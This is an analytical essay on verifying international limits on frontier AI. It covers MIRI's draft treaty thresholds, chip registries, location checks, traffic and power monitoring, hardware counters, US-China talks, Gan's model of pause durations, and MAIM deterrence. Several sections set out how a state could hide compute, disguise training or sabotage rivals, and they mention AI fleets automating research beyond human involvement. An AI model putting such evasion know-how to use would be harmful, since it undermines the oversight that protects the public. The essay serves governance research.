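A government can order its own companies to take part in a shutdown drill, but American officials can't enter a Chinese data center unless China agrees. Rivals that want to limit AI together need verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement.

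Inspectors would have to establish where the chips are, whether either side has undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are computing. States can spot large data centers and power plants on their own, using satellites and intelligence services, but they can't reliably tell what a chip is computing without the other side's help. Giving that help is risky, because evidence that proves compliance may also expose company secrets or military work. Much of the disagreement about whether verification is ready is about how much states would be willing to reveal.

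### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted the full text of a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The researchers think this could take decades. An executive council, initially with only those two countries as members, would govern the agreement. People could keep using today's AI systems.

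The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and the coalition would consolidate these chips in monitored facilities. The table shows how long two clusters would take to reach the limits if their chips ran at a third of peak 8-bit speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
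|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | None | Up to 11 days | Up to 25 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 11 days to 3 years | 25 minutes to 42 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Over 3 years | Over 42 hours |

Sixteen chips is therefore a sensible threshold for registration. An owner with just under 16 chips would need three years to break the ban, but only 11 days to train a model that requires approval. The larger cluster could break the ban in a weekend, so yearly inspections of it would be nearly useless without some monitoring between them.

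The ban is strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of either. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would the thresholds in current laws. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would weaken by a factor of four in about 15 months.

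For this reason the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. A method for training large models on many small, scattered clusters would presumably be banned for making verification harder. States that broke the rules or refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and as a last resort the coalition would disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues want worldwide enforcement because they expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years.

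They concede that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

### Finding and counting the chips

Suppose one side declares a data center with 10,000 H100s. The table lists the methods inspectors could use there. Most of the readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which grades 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. It doesn't grade interviews or intelligence, but states already use both.

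| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records and factory inspection | How many chips exist and who received them | Sales, customers and production | Trade data now; chip registry near-term |
| Counting chips on site | The declared chips are there | Location and layout of the site | Now |
| Location checks over the internet | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | Where each chip is | Near-term; needs research to resist tampering |
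| Restricting a site to inference | Large conventional training is impractical there | How the chips are connected | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Monitoring traffic and power | The site's activity looks like the declared work | When and how heavily the chips are used | Now with a cooperative operator; near-term against a cheat |
| Re-running samples of work | Selected computations match the records | Models and data, inside a trusted facility | Needs research |
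| Interviews and intelligence | Staff accounts fit the declaration | Research plans and employees' identities | Now |

Inspectors would begin by checking the chips in a data center against a registry. If manufacturers gave each chip an identity at the factory and owners recorded every transfer, 10,000 chips in a data center would match 10,000 entries in the registry. Such a registry is practical because, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometers in 2023. A cheat could copy a serial number onto another chip, so engineers are looking at ways to identify chips by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves in each one, though this needs more research.

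Records help least with chips that companies sold before the registry began, including the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If two governments accounted for 99 percent of them, the missing 200,000 could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. Scher and colleagues propose searching for missing chips through mandatory reporting, electricity data, intelligence gathering and challenge inspections, in which one side demands a visit to a site it suspects.

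Counting the chips in the declared building is easier. Inspectors can compare them with the registry and take a few away for testing, but this takes a lot of labor. If all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 had been in data centers of 10,000, there would have been 1,600 to visit, and far more if many were smaller. Consolidating the chips would reduce the number of visits, though governments would have to move expensive equipment or shut down small sites.

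Between visits, servers on the internet could check that the chips hadn't moved. A server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometers. Several servers can narrow down the chip's location. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

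A location check that times a chip's replies shows where the chip's cryptographic key is, so someone who extracted the key could answer from another machine. Even with its key still inside, a chip that went offline would stop replying. The check can alert inspectors that a declared chip may be missing, but it can't find one that nobody declared.

### Watching what the declared chips do

The simplest rule for the data center would allow it to run existing models but forbid training. Inspectors could enforce this partly through the cabling, by permitting fast connections within small groups of chips and only slow ones between groups. This would slow training, because thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights. It would interfere less with serving customers, which requires fast communication only within the small group of chips that holds one copy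 of the model.

One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Commerce Department, would limit traffic outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. A full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3 405B is 810 gigabytes, at two bytes for each of its 405 billion weights. Sending it once at that rate would take over 13 minutes, and a conventional training run repeats the exchange at every step, many thousands of times.

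But newer training methods exchange updates much less often. Startups have already used them to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, Ansari reports, and nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would block frontier training while allowing other large scientific computations. An inference-only site could also supply a training site elsewhere with data for reinforcement learning, the same loophole as in the AI Futures Project's pause. Slow connections are useful because they make cheating more expensive, but they don't prove that the site contributes nothing to a new model.

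Inspectors could instead leave the cables unchanged and record how much data passes through them, without reading its contents. They would compare this with power use and with how busy the chips are. In tests on computing clusters whose operators cooperated, software that used such signals identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model.

Suppose a data center runs 1,000 jobs, and 10 of them are secret training runs. Software that classified both kinds of job correctly 95 percent of the time would flag nine or ten of the secret runs and about 50 innocent jobs. This would still help, because inspectors could investigate 60 jobs. The larger worry is that nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises training as something else.

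Power meters have a similar limitation. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, drew a steady load of about 150 kilowatts. A meter for the whole building would register that load but couldn't distinguish it from a climate simulation that used as much electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

Inspectors would have to repeat some of the work to learn what the chips computed. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari describes, software on each chip regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The operator hands over the hashes as the work proceeds, so it can't rewrite its records later. Inspectors pick some chips and time periods at random. A cluster that both sides trust starts from one snapshot, repeats the declared work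 and checks whether it produces the next one. If the cluster's software is well designed, inspectors learn only whether the records matched.

Checking a small sample of chips can be enough to catch a secret run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 days would occupy about 585 of the 10,000 H100s. If inspectors examined the records of 50 chips chosen at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 585. To hide the run, the operator would need a false record for that chip that still matched when inspectors repeated the work, and it would have to do the declared work elsewhere to produce one. It could claim that the chip had been idle, but the power and traffic readings should show otherwise, so the methods work much better together than alone.

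The scheme still faces several problems. The logging software must resist tampering by an operator who owns the chips and can open them up. Both sides must trust the cluster that repeats the work, even though one of them may have designed its chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are purely mathematical, would remove the need for this trust, but Shavit considers current ones too inefficient for training runs of this size.

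### Asking the people who work there

Inspectors could also learn a lot without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees at labs and data centers, question them and inspect the equipment by hand, as inspectors already do at banks and nuclear plants. It argues that this, combined with data from the companies, would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

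MIRI's draft would also rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research ban, since an idea for a better algorithm leaves little trace in a data center. These methods probably work best against large projects. If each employee independently had a 2 percent chance of informing inspectors, someone would speak up in 87 percent of secret projects with 100 staff, but in only 18 percent of those with 10. The 2 percent is an assumption, and the real chance would be lower in a country that punishes informers harshly. The difficulty of detecting small projects supports Carlsmith's worry about small teams working on algorithms, and it makes the research ban harder to verify than the FLOP limits.

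### Building the limits into chips

With suitable chips, inspectors could learn much of this automatically. Ansari summarizes a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine a chip registry, licenses that chips need to keep running, and a tamper-proof counter that stops a chip after a set number of operations.

To enforce the 10²⁴-operation limit, a counter would have to add up the operations of all the chips working on one model without counting any operation twice. No single chip would come near the limit, since an H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days. In one design, a second processor sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip observes every instruction and all the data going in and out. Breaking the seal would erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

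Licenses have a different weakness. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe chips that fall to 1 percent of normal performance when a license expires. That would ruin a business, but 10,000 H100s at that speed could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 175 days. To enforce MIRI's ban, the chips would have to stop completely or inspectors would have to keep monitoring them.

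Existing chips have some of the features these checks would need. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations and can prove to an outside computer which software it started with. But the counters are meant for finding bugs and have little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. The H100's confidential computing, which shields a computation from the machine's owner, did not support work spread across several chips, according to Ansari, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Researchers also repeatedly found ways to break into Intel's earlier technology for protecting computations, which suggests that newer protections could be vulnerable too.

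Licenses also create a political problem that better engineering can't remove, because whoever issues them can turn off another country's AI industry. Some designs would require approval from several governments before a chip could run, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments those should be or what happens when one of them doesn't answer.

### Why the experts' conclusions sound so different

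Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, including counters on chips, proof of training and hardware off-switches, are also the least mature. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Harack and colleagues don't think the technology is ready either. They rate rules on what data centers compute as unverifiable for an agreement in force today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could build the technology using methods they already understand.

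Proposals differ on how much has to be built into the chip. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and repeating some of the work in a facility that both sides have checked. Old chips could stay in use. Ansari relies more on features in the chips themselves, and uses an estimate that these would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries by then, which would make it harder to get the features into every new chip.

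The four years for deployment may be about right for a treaty. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips without the new features would still make up 15 percent of the total after two years, but only 2 percent after four. A company could tolerate 15 percent, but a government worried about a secret project might not.

MIRI is more optimistic than either report. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today. Scher is also one of the many contributors to the Oxford report, which notes that its authors don't all agree with every claim. The two works address different problems. The Oxford report assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover, that developers can train large models across many small data centers, and that algorithms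 may improve quickly. MIRI's draft bans all large training runs, gathers the chips in a limited number of places and accepts some risk of leaks.

A crude limit is much easier to check than a detailed one. Inspectors can confirm that a building full of chips is powered off without knowing anything about the owner's models. If the chips are running and the rules allow only some kinds of training, inspectors need either deep access or hardware that doesn't exist yet. Two governments frightened enough to accept foreign inspectors in their data centers could probably begin verifying a halt to large training runs at declared sites within months. Governments that insisted on secrecy would more likely need five years. Nobody has yet tried either approach against a state determined to cheat.

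### What the United States and China have agreed

By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not announced any limits to verify. On September 25, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and promised to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the subject.

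Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that both favored at least minimal safeguards but hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI and mentioned an action plan for the wider relationship. Its foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

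Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work.

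Rules on AI-enabled weapons would also be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate their verifiability as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work. They are much more positive about sharing knowledge of AI risks, which states can do now if they accept that the other side might misuse it. The planned exchange of testing methods could therefore begin without waiting for new hardware, but it wouldn't restrict anyone's training.

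Better verification can make a deal possible between governments that want one but don't trust each other. Harack and colleagues give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which new ways of checking missiles helped make possible. But the governments have to want a deal in the first place, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

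## How long could a pause checked through compute last?

If the United States and China agreed to pause frontier AI and opened their data centers to inspectors, either could still cheat. The other would need time to find out and restart its own research before it fell behind. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this time the response window. In his model, the window shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply, because their stocks of chips keep growing.

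### Why time runs out

The model has a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. If both pause and the follower then secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's research speed is constant, the time it needs to catch up is

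T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the monthly progress the follower makes by itself. If diffusion at first contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. Gan chose the inputs so that the follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader, which is roughly the AI Futures Project's estimate for China.

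In the full model, compute doubles every six months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of seven months for the world's stock. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much compute as it had on the first day of the pause and does its own research four times as fast, while the gap it has to close is no wider.

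| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Time to catch up (months) | Average time to discovery that would deter cheating (months) | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

The discovery times are long because a modest chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. Gan assumes that a country values a successful secret advance at 3.2, mutual restraint at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the rival restarts development and both countries end up in the open race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent.

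Each country gains 1.5 by avoiding a race, so neither would pay more than that for inspections. Faster inspections cost more, and at the assumed price, the fastest ones the countries would pay for take 18 months on average to discover cheating. That is fast enough only while the follower needs at least 6.89 months to catch up, so the two countries can sustain the agreement through month 18.9.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
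|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, which leaves less to gain from cheating. The 31.8 months only marks where the example ends, because by then the rest of the planned 36-month pause is shorter than the time the follower would need to catch up. Even on the first day, a follower with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months.

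A government might also refuse to rely on a 32 percent chance of discovery. For a 90 percent chance of discovering cheating within 12 months, inspectors would have to find it in about five months on average. On the same assumptions, that would cost about 3.5 times as much as either country is willing to pay.

### How far to trust the dates

The exact dates deserve little confidence. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and to control over AI, and he also chose the cost of monitoring himself. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

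Monitoring cost and compute growth are the two inputs that change the date most. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, report that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. These figures can't be compared with the monitoring cost the model assumes, because the model measures costs in abstract units. The model also leaves out the military and commercial secrets a country might reveal to inspectors, which may worry governments more than the expense.

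The results depend heavily on the assumed danger of AI. In the main example, a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80 percent risk from his simulation, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it, so a threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. In a version with a much safer takeoff, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because the countries gain too little from cooperating to justify inspections.

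The model leaves out renewal and renegotiation, which might help governments sustain a real agreement, and false alarms by inspectors, which might shorten it. It also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the end of takeoff first, so the follower gains only if it can use its lead before then.

### How much compute could a country hide?

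In Gan's model, the follower can secretly run a research program that grows with its compute. If inspectors monitored every declared data center, a cheating country would probably have to use undeclared compute, which it couldn't easily expand.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten essay by a contributor to the plan. That would leave 300,000 of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 untraced. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that public data link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owner. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. Governments with access to sales records could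 presumably do better.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognized every data center that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection if its owner actively hid it, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in the public research the two relied on.

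A large site might not be detectable from its power use either. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state could run the site without connecting it to the grid.

Some people have suggested hiding such a cluster under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be very hard. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on about 16,000 H100s, had an unexpected interruption every three hours on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians couldn't walk over to replace a cable. A state could install a lot of spare equipment, but it would also need specialized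 ships to build the site, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised industrial sites more likely.

### Would a covert project need more than a decade?

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The group expects the covert project to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One reader asked why it would take so long, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive.

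The group answers that progress depends heavily on compute, and the covert project has very little. Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute allows a rough check. The project has 1/200 of the 100 million H100-equivalents doing AI research worldwide, so it would need about 14 years to do a year of the world's research. But no single company had all that compute. The group says such a project would have about 1/30 of what the leading labs had before the deal, so it would need only about five and a half years to do a year of their research.

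The result also depends on how many chips the country hides. If 1.5 percent of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents were missing and one country had them all, its project would have 3 million, six times as many as in the scenario. The two estimates would then fall to about six years and two years.

Leaked algorithms could help the project even more. Plan A would make AI research public, so a covert team could read every new result. The group hopes to limit this by having legal developers improve their models mostly with more compute, which a covert team couldn't copy. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith uses, a project with 200 times less compute could match the pre-pause frontier's training runs in about five years. Restricting research on algorithms would be a more direct remedy. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions,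 including some for finding covert projects.

The pause could be shorter still if researchers discover a way of learning that needs far less hardware than today's models, as some readers of Plan A worry they will. The AI Futures Project replies that such jumps have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to doubt that one will appear in any given year, but it is less convincing for the later 2030s in Plan A, when millions of AI systems as capable as top human experts would be at work. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that this kind of agreement becomes impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers.

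### Training on scattered hardware

A covert project might also avoid large sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which a developer splits a run among several clusters, from decentralized training, in which a community of contributors provides the hardware. Both make training harder to detect and shut down.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines a developer working under very difficult conditions. Each site has an internet connection of 100 megabits per second and at most 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The authorities monitor internet traffic and power use and inspect suspicious buildings. If communication took no time, 300 such sites running at a third of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year with only 4,800 chips in total.

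But sending one full set of updates for a model the size of Llama 3 405B over such a connection would take 18 hours. If the sites exchanged updates only once a week, they could spend about a tenth of their time on communication. The largest models that startups are reported to have trained this way, however, are only a fortieth the size of Llama 3 405B. Ansari quotes Kryś and colleagues as saying it is unclear how far these methods can keep up with the frontier.

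Consumer hardware would be even harder to police, because most proposals track only specialized AI chips. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) explores dividing training into pieces small enough for consumer hardware, so that networks of smaller actors could train capable models without a large data center. Ansari warns that if decentralized training keeps scaling up, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs.

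For now, scattering chips across very small sites would probably hurt a state's covert project more than it helped. Dividing 500,000 H100-equivalents among sites of 16 would require about 31,000 sites, each with equipment to maintain and people who might talk. Fifty sites of 10,000 would be much easier to run than that, and harder to spot than a single huge site.

### A five-year pause

Plan A would need the agreement to hold for much longer than it does in Gan's example. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, keep improving AI under joint rules until 2035, and then pause for five years at the level of top human experts. Those 60 months are more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example and nearly twice the 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. If compute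 kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold during the pause. Under Gan's equations, the follower could catch up in about five weeks by the end of the pause.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, which would allow training only in audited data centers. To use its growing stock of declared chips, a country would have to expel or deceive the inspectors. Expelling them would alert the rival immediately, though the rival might have only weeks to respond. A covert project would have to rely on its hidden chips, which would become a smaller share of the world's compute every year.

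The governments could instead stop compute from growing. By the same equations, the follower would then need about 15 months to catch up no matter when it cheated, so the response window would not shrink. But restricting compute severely could make hidden chips more valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage under Plan A, but might give it a real one if the rest of the world had dismantled its chip industry.

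Politics could end the agreement before either kind of cheating did. *Introducing Plan A* gives two precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that its own proposed agreement would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. It gives a covert project only about a 10 percent chance of building AI that surpasses top human experts by then undetected.

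## What do visible data centers and secured chips add to deterrence between AI powers?

If an agreement like Plan A collapsed, the United States and China might still hold back from racing because each feared an attack on its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI powers are already in roughly this position. They reason that no major state would let a rival build superintelligence alone, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Any state that tried should therefore expect others to sabotage the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

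The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, in which each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, a state would instead strike first to stop a rival's project. It would start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and fire missiles at data centers only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. Their main example of a bid for dominance is an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems takes over AI research with no people involved.

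The threat deters a state only if its rival would notice the bid in time and could stop it. The state must also believe that the rival would act, and must expect to do better by holding back than by carrying on.

### What the compute measures are for

Transparency about data centers should help rivals distinguish a site running a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI, from one that only answers customers' questions. Rivals could then detect a real recursion and avoid attacking harmless sites. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and might be less likely to start a war.

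Chip security is mainly meant to keep terrorists from using AI to design a virus or attack a power grid. Terrorists own no large data centers that a state could threaten, so governments would instead track who has each high-end chip. The chips could also check their own location and stop working if someone moved them without permission.

Visible data centers and secured chips do more to deter training a dangerous model than running one. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Llama 3 405B takes up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight H100s. Even MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't require anyone to register a cluster that small. A group that obtained the weights of a dangerous model could probably find enough hardware to run it, so the weights have to be protected as well as the chips.

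But MAIM also relies on states being able to spy on AI companies and break into their systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that people who favor MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. States have far better hackers than most terrorists, so a company could in principle keep out terrorists but not states. But a state that breaks in can steal the model as well as sabotage it, and who else gets a copy then depends on that state's own security.

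A chip registry largely avoids this conflict. If governments shared the records, the entries that help keep chips away from terrorists would also help rivals confirm how much compute each side has.

### Seeing a bid in time

States can already find very large data centers with satellites, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are unreliable signs of progress towards superintelligence. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. It might also miss progress that came from a better algorithm. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials partly because DeepSeek had built it with much less infrastructure than comparable American models needed.

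Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to several of MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. DeepSeek's R1 is also a weaker counterexample than it seems, because running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes a lot of compute even if each model was cheap to train.

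The chips for that fleet may already be in place, though. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025. If it moved those chips from serving customers to automated research, satellite images of its data centers would not change. Rivals would need spies or inspectors to find out how the chips were being used.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that companies automate research gradually, so a rival may never be able to say clearly that someone has crossed the line. By the time recursive self-improvement is obvious, it may be too late to stop it. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Those are easier to monitor, but a state that agreed to such a line would also give up many harmless uses of AI.

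Hendrycks and Khoja don't think the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a good argument that vague threats can deter. It doesn't help much with detection, because a country would notice immediately if its power grid failed but may not notice a rival starting a recursion.

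### Stopping the project

An attack that destroys chips delays a developer in the same way as any other cut in compute. The table shows the share of a developer's compute that an attacker would have to destroy to cause a given delay, if effective compute kept growing at the same rate afterwards.

| Delay | Share to destroy at 15-fold growth a year | Share to destroy at 100-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
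| 3 months | 49% | 68% |
| 6 months | 74% | 90% |
| 12 months | 93% | 99% |

Covert sabotage would be unlikely to do this much damage. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. If a worm destroyed 11 percent of a developer's chips, it would delay the developer by about 16 days at 15-fold annual growth. An attacker could corrupt a training run instead, but the developer could go back to an earlier saved version.

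The victim could also use other chips. American hyperscalers owned more than six times as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so if China had destroyed all of OpenAI's compute, the US government could have replaced it by diverting compute from other customers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined state might put its data centers underground or spread training across many sites.

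Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Protecting them would take time and money that the state could otherwise spend on AI research, and would signal to rivals that it was preparing a bid. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would make losses much harder to replace. Delaney mentions that China could also secretly insert malicious code into an American model, or just claim that it had. The US military might then be afraid to use the model even though every chip still worked.

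These replies make it plausible that sabotage could slow a project substantially, but there is less reason to think it could stop one. MIRI's analysis describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other covertly and both kept developing AI, though more slowly. Spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did not halt AI development in any of the exercises its author had seen. Such games mostly reflect the assumptions of their designers and players, and the analysis acknowledges that the sample is small.

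### Believing the threat

A state can doubt that its rival would dare to attack its AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that people see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as an act of war. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could try to encourage this preference by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

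Hendrycks and Khoja say critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. In their view, sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who did it, because the state still expects its project to fail. But they also want early, mild attacks to warn a state that its rival is running out of patience. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, since the victim may blame criminals or a software fault. If the victim can tell who was responsible, the attacker has to worry about retaliation.

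Better cyber defenses could make the threat of attack more dangerous without making it more believable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing, but warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a war.

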